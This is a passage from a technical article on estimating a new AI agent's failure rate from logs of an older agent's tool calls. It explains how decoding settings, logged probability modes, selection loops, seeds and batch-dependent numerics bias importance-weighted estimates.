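At $T=0.5$ the exponent is 2, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing by their sum, 0.46, gives 0.783, 0.196 and 0.022. An evaluator who knows the temperature and has all three model probabilities can do this calculation later. With these denominators the estimate returns to 0.2.

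The logged call's probability alone is not enough to calculate its probability at another temperature, because the denominator depends on the probabilities of all the alternatives. If the model had spread the other 0.9 evenly over nine calls, the denominator would have been 0.1, and delete would have kept its probability of 0.1 at any temperature.

Servers can supply the full scores. NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs* page lists an option, off by default, that returns the scores for all generated tokens, and vLLM's code can return log-probabilities for the entire vocabulary. The obstacle is storage, because with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and four bytes per score, the scores take up about half a megabyte per generated token and about 2.6 gigabytes for a 5,000-token trajectory. Recording each token's sampling probability when it is drawn would take four bytes per token.

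Many logs contain a compromise, the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. How well this works depends on the direction of the temperature. Let $r$ be the total probability of the tokens missing from the log and $m$ the smallest probability among those present. For $T<1$, no missing token has a probability above $m$, so together they add at most

$$\sum_{j\ \text{missing}} p_j^{1/T} \;\le\; r\, m^{1/T-1}$$

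to the denominator. If five tokens cover 0.99 and the fifth has probability 0.01, the missing part at $T=0.5$ is at most 0.0001, while the five contribute at least 0.196. The resulting error is below 0.1%. At $T=2$ the exponent is one half, which inflates small probabilities. A hundred thousand missing tokens that share a probability of 0.01 could add 32 to a denominator to which the five contribute about 2 at most. Ignoring them could overstate a logged token's probability by a factor of 15 or more.

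A log that stores one total per tool call is worse off. For a string $s$ of several tokens, the correct log-probability is

$$\ln \mu(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_k \ln p(s_k \mid h, s_{<k}) \;-\; \sum_k \ln \sum_j p(j \mid h, s_{<k})^{1/T}$$

Dividing the total log-probability by $T$ gives only the first term, so it is a mistake to stop there. The second term requires the probabilities of the alternative tokens at every position.

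Even a perfect correction cannot make up for actions that the old agent almost never took. At $T=0.2$, the running example gives delete a probability of about 0.000125 and a correct weight of about 1,600. A log of 1,000 decisions would contain no deletions in 88% of cases, so the estimate would be zero. In most of the other cases it would contain one deletion, and the estimate would be 1.6, which is impossible because a failure rate cannot exceed 1. The method is right on average across many logs, but the estimate from a single log can be far off.

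### Truncation leaves nothing to reweight

With top-p 0.9 added to the temperature of 0.5, the sampler discards delete, because read and write together already have probability 0.978. It rescales read and write to 0.8 and 0.2, so a thousand decisions would yield about 800 reads, 200 writes and no deletions. The weighted failure rate is zero, as it was with the top-p of 0.85 in the opening section, and its standard error is also zero because every term in the sum is zero.

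Truncation has now made the correct sampling probability of delete zero. Even if the evaluator knows this exactly, along with every setting and score, the log contains no outcome of a deletion to weight. A wrong temperature attaches the wrong probability to a logged deletion, but its outcome is still in the log.

With correct sampling probabilities, the evaluator can at least measure how much is missing. The average weight settles at the probability that the target policy gives to the logging policy's support:

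$$E_\mu[w] = \sum_{a:\,\mu(a)>0} \mu(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)} = \pi(\text{support of } \mu)$$

The average weight here is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.8, so the log does not cover 0.2 of the new agent's behaviour. The failure rate could be anywhere from zero, if none of that uncovered behaviour fails, to 0.2, if all of it does. Nothing in the log narrows this range. Using the model probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 as denominators would give an average weight of 0.87, and the uncovered part would appear to be 0.13.

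The range widens quickly for trajectories. If a trajectory has ten such decisions, the log covers only 0.8 to the tenth power, or 11%, of what the new agent would do. The failure rate could be as high as 89% even if the log contains no failures.

Giving both agents the same decoding settings does not guarantee common support. At temperature 0.5, the new agent's probabilities for read and write add up to 0.895, just below the top-p threshold of 0.9, so delete remains available and the agent chooses it in about a tenth of its decisions. The old agent never deletes under the same settings. At temperature 1, the old agent's probabilities for read and write add up to exactly 0.9, so whether it can delete depends on rounding.

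Truncation acts on tokens, and harm may depend on a token deep inside a tool call. Suppose the delete tool survives truncation and the model then chooses a path, with probability 0.97 for a temporary folder and 0.03 for the user's documents. At top-p 0.95 the agent only deletes temporary files, so the log contains many deletions, all harmless. The average weight at the tool level is close to 1, so no gap appears there, and an outcome model trained on the log would predict that deletion is safe. An evaluator has to check support at the level where the damage occurs, which in this case is the path.

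### The order of temperature and truncation

The order in which the software applies temperature and top-p can change the sampling probabilities. With temperature 0.5 and top-p 0.75, if the software applies temperature first, read has probability 0.783, which passes the threshold alone, so read becomes the only possible call. If the software truncates first, read has only 0.6, so write stays in as well, and the agent then draws read with probability 0.8 and write with probability 0.2. The same two recorded settings could therefore mean that a logged read had a sampling probability of 1 or 0.8, depending on the order.

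The difference is more serious at a high temperature. At temperature 2, the three probabilities are 0.473, 0.334 and 0.193. With top-p 0.85, the agent picks delete in almost a fifth of its decisions if the server applies temperature first, but never picks it if the server truncates first.

In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report that the serving programs HuggingFace, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature before truncation by default, while llama.cpp truncates first. They also found that, with temperature applied first, top-p 0.9 kept a median of 2 candidate tokens at temperature 1 and about 90,000 at temperature 2 in long forced writing tasks with ten models. Min-p with a threshold of 0.1 kept 1 and 14 at the same temperatures.

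The figures for temperature 1 matter most for log reuse. A median of 2 means that an ordinary top-p setting left the model with at most two tokens to choose from in at least half of all steps. These figures come from writing fiction rather than calling tools, but a model that follows a rigid call format is probably surer of its next token, so even fewer tokens would survive truncation. Truncated logs therefore usually lose support, and it is still unclear whether the lost tokens matter.

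These results also suggest that an operator who wants a reusable log can drop truncation at temperature 1 with little loss in performance. In one test, coding agents built on the model Qwen3.5-9B tried to resolve 50 software issues. Top-p 0.9 and untruncated sampling both resolved 46%, and none of the differences between the six sampling rules was statistically significant. With 50 issues the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the test could have missed a moderate drop. At temperature 1.5 both fell to 0%, while min-p still resolved 48%, so at higher temperatures the agent needs a truncation rule such as min-p to function. Without truncation, the old agent will sometimes take the rare harmful action, which is a reason to collect a reusable log in a sandbox.

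Two smaller ambiguities have the same effect. The first is whether the software rescales the probabilities between the top-k and top-p cuts. In the running example at temperature 1, with top-k 2 and top-p 0.65, the software keeps only read if it rescales and keeps both read and write if it does not. The second comes from a decay factor in TensorRT-LLM that shrinks top-p as generation proceeds. If top-p starts at 0.95 and falls by a tenth with each token, delete can be sampled when the tool's name is the first token but not when it is the second.

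The table lists the main cases. The last column gives the estimate for the new agent when the evaluator uses the model probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 as denominators. The true value is 0.2 in every case.

| Decoding settings of the old agent | read | write | delete | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.473 | 0.334 | 0.193 | 0.39 |
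| Temperature 0.5 | 0.783 | 0.196 | 0.022 | 0.043 |
| Bias of −2 on delete | 0.657 | 0.328 | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| Temperature 0.5, then top-p 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5, then top-p 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p 0.75, then temperature 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

### Raw and processed probabilities

The logged number depends on when the server records it. According to vLLM's user guide, the program has four modes, which return either scores or log-probabilities, raw or processed. Raw values, the default, are taken before all the steps in the first table, and processed values are taken after them, including temperature, top-k and top-p. For a deletion at temperature 0.5, the raw log-probability corresponds to a probability of 0.1 and the processed one to 0.022.

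vLLM's previous engine, V0, reported values after applying penalties and temperature. V1, announced in January 2025, switched the default to raw values. A team that upgraded without changing its agent would have seen the logged probability of a deletion rise from 0.022 to 0.1. A log that spans the upgrade contains both kinds of values, with nothing in the numbers to indicate which kind each one is.

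Reinforcement learning, like off-policy evaluation, needs correct probabilities. One program generates the responses, another trains on them, and corrections for the difference between the two programs use a ratio of probabilities. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists top-p sampling and the reporting mode among the causes of mismatch, and concludes that the sampler must report the distribution it drew from. Its experiments avoid the issue by sampling at temperature 1 without truncation, where raw and processed values are the same.

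The processed mode has an exception when every request in a batch uses greedy decoding. vLLM's code then returns the softmax after masks and penalties, without applying temperature. The reported probability of read would be 0.6, although the agent chose it with certainty. An evaluator who divides by 0.6 treats a deterministic agent as random, so the absence of deletions looks like evidence about an action the agent could have taken.

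Secondary sources on these modes conflict. On vLLM's forum, the answers in *How to get probs directly* and *Given a completion text for a fixed prompt text, how to calculate* describe values computed after temperature is applied as a planned feature. Those answers are out of date, since the current guide and source code both include it. For TensorRT-LLM, a sampling-parameters page hosted outside NVIDIA's site lists a raw mode, which is the default, and a processed mode that includes temperature, top-k and top-p. NVIDIA's own description of its log-probability option does not mention these modes. TensorRT-LLM also sets the mode per request, whereas vLLM sets it with a server flag, so a single TensorRT-LLM log could mix raw and processed values.

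To check whether an installed version of the server reports probabilities from before or after temperature is applied, the evaluator can send the same prompt at temperature 1 and at 0.5 and compare the probabilities returned for the first token. If they agree up to rounding, the server computes them before applying temperature. Repeating the test with a logit bias and with a strict top-p shows whether the reported probabilities include those steps.

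### Hosted services and hidden defaults

A customer of a hosted service cannot read the sampler's code. *Using logprobs* (2023), a recipe that OpenAI has since archived, describes how users of the company's interface could request the log-probability of each output token and of up to five alternatives. It does not state whether these values come from before or after temperature is applied, but its examples strongly suggest before. The recipe's code sets temperature to zero, yet for one headline the service returned 97.23% for the category "Art" and 1.39% for "Sports". Greedy decoding would have given them sampling probabilities of 1 and 0, so the reported values cannot have been the probabilities used for the draw.

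kinianlo reports, without giving a date, that OpenAI changed its service to return log-probabilities from before logit bias is applied, rather than after. The archived recipe does not cover this. If kinianlo is right, an agent with a bias of −2 on delete would have logged a probability of 0.015 for a deletion before the change and 0.1 afterwards, both at temperature 1.

This error is easier to undo than an error from temperature. The denominator in the bias formula equals $1 + \sum_{j \in B} p_j\,(e^{\Delta_j} - 1)$, where $B$ is the set of biased tokens, so the evaluator needs only those tokens' probabilities. For a single bias on delete, the denominator is 1 + 0.1 × (0.135 − 1) = 0.914, and the logged 0.1 becomes 0.1 × 0.135 / 0.914, or 0.015. But if many tokens carry a bias, some of them will be missing from a list of five.

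An evaluator's options with a hosted agent depend on what the service exposes, which can vary by model as well as by provider. If the service accepts a temperature and returns a few alternatives with their probabilities, the bound given earlier applies, and low temperatures are manageable. If it accepts the settings but returns no probabilities, the log records the sampler settings but not the probabilities they were applied to. If it fixes its settings and keeps them private, the evaluator has only the actions and must infer the missing quantities.

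Even on a server that the operator controls, a blank settings field in the log does not show how the agent sampled, because defaults differ between serving programs. TensorRT-LLM uses greedy decoding when a request omits temperature, top-k and top-p. Furiosa's *SamplingParams class* page describes a serving program that takes its defaults from a configuration file that comes with the model. If that file set temperature to 0.6 and top-p to 0.95, the agent in the running example would read with probability 0.76, write with probability 0.24 and never delete. The same request would produce only reads on TensorRT-LLM, and a mix of reads, writes and deletes on a server that samples at temperature 1 without truncation.

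### Best-of-n, retries and filters

The logging policy includes everything that happens between sampling a token and executing a call. Many agents do not execute the model's first output.

In *best-of-n* selection, the software generates several candidates and keeps one. TensorRT-LLM has a `best_of` setting that generates the requested number of sequences and returns those with the highest total log-probability. vLLM deprecated the equivalent feature in V1, but an operator can write the same loop outside the server, and the server's logs will not show the selection.

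Suppose the selector ranks the actions, with no ties between different ones. Let $G(a)$ be the probability that a single draw ranks no higher than $a$. The selected action is $a$ if all $n$ draws rank no higher than $a$ and at least one of them is $a$, so

$$\mu_n(a) = G(a)^n - \left(G(a) - \mu(a)\right)^n$$

If the file-handling agent draws two calls at temperature 1 and keeps the more probable one, it executes read with probability 0.84, write with 0.15 and delete with 0.01. The server correctly reports 0.1 for each draw of delete. Using that figure as the probability of the executed action gives an estimated failure rate of 0.02, a tenth of the true rate.

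By the formula, $\mu_n(a)$ is at most $n\,\mu(a)$, but it can be smaller than $\mu(a)$ by any factor. The bias identity then implies that the estimated failure rate for a single decision can be at most $n$ times too high, but there is no limit to how far it can be too low. A careful operator would install a selector that avoids dangerous calls, and this makes the estimate too low, which is the unsafe direction. With four candidates, the agent deletes only if all four draws are deletions, which happens once in 10,000 decisions.

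Logging the rejected candidates helps estimate $G$, since they show what else the model might have done. They have no outcomes, however, because they were never executed.

Retries cause a smaller error in one common case, when the software discards a malformed call and draws again from the same context until it gets a valid one. Every valid string then becomes more likely by the same factor, $1/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the probability of a malformed draw. Suppose the old agent attempts a deletion with probability 0.1, and half of those attempts lack a required argument. Then $\rho$ is 0.05, and the agent executes a deletion with probability 0.053. If the log contains the probability of the accepted string, 0.05, the estimate for a new agent that always writes deletions correctly is 0.21, about 5% too high. If the log contains the probability of attempting any deletion, 0.1, the estimate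 is 0.105.

Often the software also shows the model an error message before the second attempt. This changes the context, so the first formula no longer applies. The simplest treatment is to count each attempt as a step of the trajectory, with its own probability and the error message as the observation. A log that keeps only the final attempt omits part of the history that the action depended on.

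An output filter, or a person who approves risky calls, can change both the records and what they mean. Suppose a filter stops 90 of every 100 deletions. If the log keeps the blocked calls and marks them as harmless, the weighted estimate is 0.02. That is the correct failure rate for the new agent behind the same filter, but only a tenth of its failure rate without one. If the log drops the blocked calls, 10 deletions remain among 910 records. The estimate is then 0.022, which is nearly the same, but the log contains no sign of the filter.

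Records can also go missing because of what happened after the action. Li, Zhou and Lan describe a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where systems filter responses by reward or defer long ones, so the makeup of the batch depends on the outcome. In an agent log, a run that crashes the machine may never reach the database. If the records of half the harmful deletions are lost this way, the estimate in the running example is about 0.105. Correct action probabilities do not fix this, because the chance that a record survives depends on its outcome and the importance weight does not account for that chance. Li, Zhou and Lan's remedy is to form training batches without regard to outcomes. The equivalent for a safety log is to open the record before the action runs, so that a missing outcome is visible.

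## Seeds and batch-dependent arithmetic

Two runs of the same agent on the same prompt can end in different actions even with identical decoding settings. The sampler may draw different random numbers, and the server, which processes many requests together, may compute slightly different scores depending on what else it is processing. The *batch state* is the set of other requests present when the server computes a token, and the resulting order of computation.

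Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, write a model's output as a function of the prompt, the seed and the batch state, for a fixed model and deployment. For a single action this is $a = f(h, s, b)$, with $s$ for the seed and $b$ for the batch state. The probability of the action depends on which of these inputs one holds fixed:

| Held fixed | Averaged over | Probability of the action |
|---|---|---|
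| history, seed, batch state | nothing | 0 or 1 |
| history, batch state | seeds | $\mu(a \mid h, b)$, the *conditional* probability |
| history | seeds and batch states | $\bar\mu(a \mid h)$, the *averaged* probability |

The sampler makes its draw with the conditional probability, so this is the number a correctly configured server reports.

### Seeds and replay

In the running example, the sampler might draw a number $u$ between 0 and 1 and choose read if $u$ is below 0.6, write if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and delete if it is higher. A seed that produces $u = 0.95$ always leads to a deletion, so the deletion has probability 1 given that seed. But an evaluator who puts 1 in the denominator for every logged action gives deletions a weight of 0.2 instead of 2, and the estimated failure rate falls from 0.2 to 0.02. The weight has to correct for how often the old agent deletes files across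 many draws, so the denominator for a deletion should be 0.1, its probability when the seed is not fixed.

Seeds let an engineer replay a logged decision and get the same action. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016) describes a service for randomised online decisions that handles propensities and seeds in separate software layers. The first layer computes a probability for each action. The second draws an action from these probabilities, using a random-number generator seeded with a key for the interaction and an application ID. It uses each generator only once. Decisions are therefore reproducible, and different uses of the service do not share random numbers.

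The serving program SGLang does something similar for language models. As LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains, it adds random noise of a particular form, called Gumbel noise, to the scores and takes the highest total:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \left(\frac{z_i}{T} + g_i\right), \qquad g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$$

If the $u_i$ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1, the sampler picks token $i$ with exactly its softmax probability $p_T(i)$. If a seed fixes them, the same scores always give the same token, at any temperature.

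Replay also requires the same scores, which can change slightly with the state of the batch. Suppose the change moves the boundaries between tokens on the $u$ scale by a total of 0.001. The same seed then gives a different token with probability 0.001, and over 1,000 tokens the chance of at least one difference is 63%. Xin and colleagues built a serving system that removes the dependence on the batch, and it replayed all 512 seeded responses bit for bit on each of three models. In their tests of SGLang's deterministic mode, seeded outputs stayed the same when every request in the batch sampled with temperature, but changed in all 20 tests in which another request used greedy decoding or top-p.

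### One seed for every episode

Suppose a developer fixes the seed in the agent's configuration file, and the agent receives the same prompt 1,000 times. If the seed gives $u = 0.5$, the log contains 1,000 reads. The recorded probability of 0.6 and the weight of 0.83 are correct for each read, but the estimated failure rate is zero, with a standard error of zero and an effective sample size of 1,000. A seed that gives $u = 0.95$ would produce 1,000 deletions and an estimated failure rate of 2.

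Averaged over all the seeds the developer might have chosen, the estimate is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which is correct. However, the log contains only one random draw, copied 1,000 times, so the estimate has the same standard deviation as a single record, 0.6, and adding more records does not reduce it. The usual standard error formulas assume independent draws, so they don't account for this. The average weight, which should be near 1, can reveal the problem. It is 0.83 for the log of reads, but it would be exactly 1 for a log of 1,000 writes, so this check would not detect the problem there.

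Prompts usually differ between episodes, which weakens the link. If any two records that share the seed have correlation $\rho$ in their weighted outcomes, and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + (n-1)\rho\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.01, 1,000 records are equivalent to 91 independent ones, and adding more records under that seed would never bring the equivalent above 100. The size of the correlation depends on the sampler. If the noise depends only on the seed and the token's position, every episode gets the same noise at a given position. If the software also mixes the prompt into the seed, only repeated prompts get the same noise.

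*Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in production. Microsoft's support bot builds its seed from the user's ID and query, so that a user who repeats a question gets the same answer. An earlier version took the ID from another system, and that ID suddenly became empty for a large part of the traffic. The seed then depended on the query alone, so all the affected users who typed the same words got the same draw, and the offline estimates stopped matching the online results.

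A developer can make the problem worse by choosing the seed after seeing the results. If they try several seeds and keep one that lets the agent pass its tests, the agent had no chance of deleting a file in those tests, whatever probability the server reported. Averaging over seeds then no longer gives 0.2. Choosing a new seed for each episode in advance and logging it allows replay and keeps the draws independent.

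### How other requests change the arithmetic

Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,230 three times. Each time, it gets 1,234 and rounds back to 1,230. If it first adds two of the fours to get 8, then adds 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Adding the last 4 gives 1,244, which also rounds to 1,240.

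Computing the scores for one token involves an enormous number of sums. Programs called kernels carry these out on a graphics processor, dividing the work among its many processing units. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how this division depends on the batch, using a row of four numbers and two processing units. If the batch contains only this row, the kernel splits the row to keep both units busy and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If the batch contains four rows, both units can be kept busy without splitting, so each takes whole rows and computes $((a+b)+c)+d$. For the row 1,230, 4, 4, 4, with every result rounded to three significant digits, the sum is 1,240 when the row is alone and 1,230 in the batch of four, while the exact sum is 1,242.

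*God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) shows real kernel code with the same structure, in which the batch size determines the number of splits and therefore the order of addition. The batch size depends on how busy the server is. Serving programs admit new requests and remove finished ones between tokens, so the batch size can change at every step of a response, for reasons that the requester cannot see.

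*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) argues that the unpredictable order in which parallel processing units finish, a common explanation for varying results, plays almost no role. The kernels that compute a language model's scores do not normally depend on which unit finishes first. The lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got identical bits every time. But when it computed the first row alone instead of in a batch of 2,048 rows, the results differed by up to 1,669, in a test where individual products reached about a million. Results can therefore vary because the batch varies, even though the computation is repeatable for a given batch.

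Xin and colleagues point out that rounding can also change when a server reuses stored results for text it has already processed, because this changes how it groups the remaining additions. Batching can also have effects beyond rounding. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of many sub-networks, and *DiFR* (2025) notes that other requests in the batch can influence which ones. Some 8-bit number formats scale a whole batch by a common factor, so one request's values affect the precision of another's.

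Some changes in load have no effect. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) compared log-probabilities at many batch sizes and found groups of sizes that gave identical results, presumably because the kernels divided the work in the same way. These groups became rarer as the text grew longer.

### One prompt and a thousand greedy completions

To measure how much these differences matter in practice, Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the answers should have been the same, because greedy decoding uses no random numbers.

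All 1,000 answers agreed on the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, after "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in", 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Greedy decoding picks the highest-scoring token, so the top two scores must have been close enough for a rounding difference to reverse their order. The model then continued from different text, and later near-ties split the answers further.

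Such splits change the wording much more often than the result. Xin and colleagues ran 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load with greedy decoding. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the load changed the text of 790 answers (60%) but the final number in only 33 (2.5%). For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 484 and 16. If agents behave similarly, their tool calls will be more stable than their reasoning. But this comparison may be too favourable, because differently worded solutions to a mathematics problem can still reach its one correct answer, while an agent cannot undo some actions, such as deleting a file.

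### Kernels with a fixed order of addition

A *batch-invariant* kernel divides and adds each request's numbers the same way at every batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 answers were identical. Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they cannot use the fastest division of work for each batch.

The measured slowdown from determinism varies widely. *LLM-42* (2026) points out that offering determinism only to some customers can still slow down others, because if one request in a batch needs it, the whole batch has to use the slower kernels.

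| Source | What it measured | Cost compared with standard kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | 1,000 short outputs from an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU | 55 seconds instead of 26, then 42 with a better attention kernel |
| LMSYS | Total time for 256 requests to a model of the same size | 34% longer on average |
| *LLM-42* | A single deterministic request joining a batch | 56% lower throughput |
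| Zhao and colleagues | Throughput on much larger models | up to 74% lower |
| Xin and colleagues | Time per output token on four GPUs, existing deterministic modes | 1.67 to 10.3 times as long |
| Xin and colleagues | The same, with their own system | 1.04 to 1.17 times as long |

Much of the spread comes from differences in test conditions. LMSYS tested a small model on one GPU with a fixed set of requests. Xin and colleagues tested larger models under simulated live traffic, where requests queue when the server is too slow. Some of their highest ratios come from runs in which the queue kept growing. Their own system keeps the fast kernels but fixes the few values through which the batch affects which kernel runs. Zhao and colleagues instead process each new prompt alone and then pad every batch to the same size, which gave 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels.

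Adoption is still limited. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page describes the feature as a beta that the operator has to enable. SGLang also requires a flag, and LMSYS recommended its mode mainly for debugging. *LLM-42* found that deterministic inference was largely confined to debugging and verification. An exception is *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which reports using batch-invariant kernels throughout training and inference with minimal overhead, though this is the developer's own account. An evaluator should therefore assume that a log comes from a batch-dependent server unless the server's configuration shows otherwise.

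Even a deterministic mode may not cover every case. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared complete sets of scores from vLLM and SGLang while varying the batch, how the server split the prompt, and the reuse of stored results. With Llama3.1-8B, both vLLM configurations and one of SGLang's two passed every comparison. The other SGLang configuration matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between scores computed during generation and scores computed by reading the finished text. With Gemma3-4B, all four configurations showed mismatches in every category. vLLM's list of tested models includes a Gemma 2 model but no Gemma 3, so an operator should check that list for the agent's model. Qin and colleagues add that a mismatch is not necessarily a bug, since the guarantees of these modes may not extend to that case.

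### The probability from the pass that drew the action

None of this makes a correctly reported probability wrong. Suppose the server draws action $a$ in batch state $b$ with probability $\mu(a \mid h, b)$ and the log stores that number. Let $\ell(h, a, b)$ be the chance that the action leads to a failure, which may depend on $b$ because load can affect outcomes as well as scores. For example, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* mentions that agents' pass rates seem to vary with the time of day, probably because traffic affects response times, though Anthropic has not measured this formally.

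The quantity to estimate is the new agent's failure rate under the same mix of loads:

$$V = E_b\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\,\ell(h, a, b)\right]$$

With the conditional probability in the denominator, the expected value of the weighted outcome in any one batch state is

$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid h, b)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid h)}{\mu(a \mid h, b)}\,\ell(h, a, b) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\,\ell(h, a, b)$$

The probability cancels within each batch state. Averaging the right-hand side over batch states then gives $V$, so the estimate is unbiased. The log need not record the batch state, and the evaluator need not know how often each state occurred or how it affected outcomes.

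The proof requires support in every batch state, a random number behind the draw that has no other connection to the outcome, and a log that contains the probability the sampler used. *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments via Martingale AIPW/DML with Logged Propensities* (2026) states the last condition for randomised experiments in general: the log must record the probability that the software actually passed to the randomising step. This condition needs care on servers that compute a token twice. The system in *LLM-42* generates tokens with fast kernels, checks them with a fixed order of addition and replaces any that do not match. Its log should contain the probability from the check, which determines the final token.

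The argument extends to trajectories if we treat the batch state at each step as an unlogged part of the observation. The batch-state terms then cancel along with the environment's, as long as the new agent would run under the same load. Even with perfect weights, a log from a lightly loaded test server does not show how the new agent would fail under heavy traffic.

A numerical example shows how recomputing the probabilities goes wrong. Suppose the agent deletes with probability 0.05 in quiet batches and 0.15 in busy ones, the two are equally common, and the log stores the probability used for each draw. A deletion has a weight of 4 in a quiet batch and 1.33 in a busy one, so the estimate is 0.2 in both (0.05 × 4 and 0.15 × 1.33).

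If the server reported nothing, the evaluator might recompute the probabilities later, in batches unrelated to the original ones. A deletion drawn at 0.05 may then get a recomputed probability of 0.15, or the reverse, and the estimate rises to 0.27, as it did earlier for a log that recorded these two values at random. If load does not affect outcomes, recomputation multiplies the contribution of each action by

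$$\bar\mu(a \mid h)\; E_{b'}\!\left[\frac{1}{\mu(a \mid h, b')}\right] \ge 1$$

where $b'$ is the batch state at the time of recomputation. The factor is 1 only if the probability does not vary with the batch. The differences of 0.05 and 0.15 are far larger than rounding would normally cause for a single token, but small differences multiply over long strings. Batch dependence is therefore mainly a problem for recomputed probabilities, and differences between the software that serves a model and the software that rescores its text add to it.

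Errors in the new agent's probability matter less because this probability is in the numerator of the weight, so the errors enter the weight linearly. If the evaluator computes the probability in a randomly chosen batch state for each record, the errors average out over many records, again provided that load does not affect outcomes.

### Averaging the probability over batch states

The evaluator could also divide by the averaged probability $\bar\mu(a \mid h)$. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010) gives an argument for this, using logs from a system that chose advertisements by fixed rules and occasionally changed the rules. For example, the system might always show a certain kind of user advertisement A on Monday and B on Tuesday. If the two days have equally many comparable visitors, the log is as good as one from a system that picked between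 A and B at random. The paper proves that, in expectation, an estimate from a sequence of such rules equals the estimate from a single random policy with the averaged probabilities. The proof assumes that users and their responses come from the same distribution throughout, and that the rules do not depend on the data used for the evaluation.

Batch states can take the place of days in this argument, but the first assumption then means that load must have no bearing on outcomes. Without it, the estimate with averaged probabilities settles at

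$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{E_b\left[\mu(a \mid h, b)\,\ell(h, a, b)\right]}{\bar\mu(a \mid h)} = V + \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_b\left(\mu(a \mid h, b),\, \ell(h, a, b)\right)}{\bar\mu(a \mid h)}$$

The last term is the bias. It is zero if the action's probability and its risk are uncorrelated across loads, which includes the case where either one does not vary with load.

Suppose, in the example with quiet and busy batches, that an automatic backup saves every deleted file when the server is quiet but never finishes in time when it is busy. The new agent deletes with probability 0.2, and half of its deletions do harm, so its true failure rate is 0.1. Weighting by the conditional probabilities gives estimated failure rates of 0 in quiet batches and 0.2 in busy ones, which average to the correct 0.1. Using the averaged probability of 0.1 instead gives every deletion a weight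 of 2. The estimate is then 0.15, which is too high because the old agent made most of its deletions in busy periods, when they did harm. If deletions did harm only in quiet periods, the estimate would be 0.05.

Load and harm can be connected for non-technical reasons. For example, users at busy hours may have more valuable files than other users. If the prompt does not show this, the outcome still depends on load even after conditioning on the history $h$.

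If load is unrelated to outcomes, using averaged probabilities cannot increase the variance, because the averaged weight is the mean of the conditional weights for the same action. In the example, when every deletion does harm, the variance per record is 0.36 with the averaged probability and 0.49 with the conditional ones. For short tool calls, this gain should be small if batches differ only by ordinary rounding. If an action's probability in every batch is within 1% of its average, the bias is also small, at most about 1% of the true rate.

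The conditional probability is also much easier to obtain, because the server has already computed it for the draw and only has to store it. To find the average, the evaluator would have to run the old agent many times under the same server load as when it acted, or estimate it from the log.

### Greedy decoding

With greedy decoding, the probability of every action conditional on the batch state is 0 or 1, so the old agent has full support in a batch only if the new agent would make the same choice every time. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) describes the same problem for systems that rank items by a fixed rule. In that setting, the usual support conditions never hold, so the standard weighted estimates are unavoidably, and often substantially, biased. The paper's remedy relies on randomness outside the policy, in which displayed items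 users look at and click. The batch state could provide outside randomness for language models, since averaging over it can give an action a probability between 0 and 1 even though each conditional probability is 0 or 1.

This does not help in the running example, because read has twice the probability of write and six times that of delete, and rounding will not close such gaps. The log contains only reads, each with a weight of 0.5, so it covers half of what the new agent would do. The new agent's failure rate could be anywhere between 0 and 0.5.

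Now suppose that at another decision the scores for read and delete are almost equal. Greedy decoding picks read in 99.2% of batches and delete in 0.8%, as in the split over Feynman's birthplace. The new agent would read with probability 0.8 and delete with probability 0.2, and every deletion does harm, so its true failure rate is 0.2. The two denominators give very different results for 1,000 records:

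| Probability used for a logged deletion | Weight of a deletion | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional: 1 | 0.2 | 0.0016 |
| Averaged: 0.008 | 25 | 0.2, with a standard error of 0.07 |

The conditional estimate is wrong because no batch state gives both actions a nonzero probability. The evaluator can detect this from the average weight, which is about 0.795. The log therefore covers about 79.5% of the new agent's behaviour, and the evaluator can conclude that the failure rate lies between 0.0016 and 0.206. The true rate is near the top of this interval.

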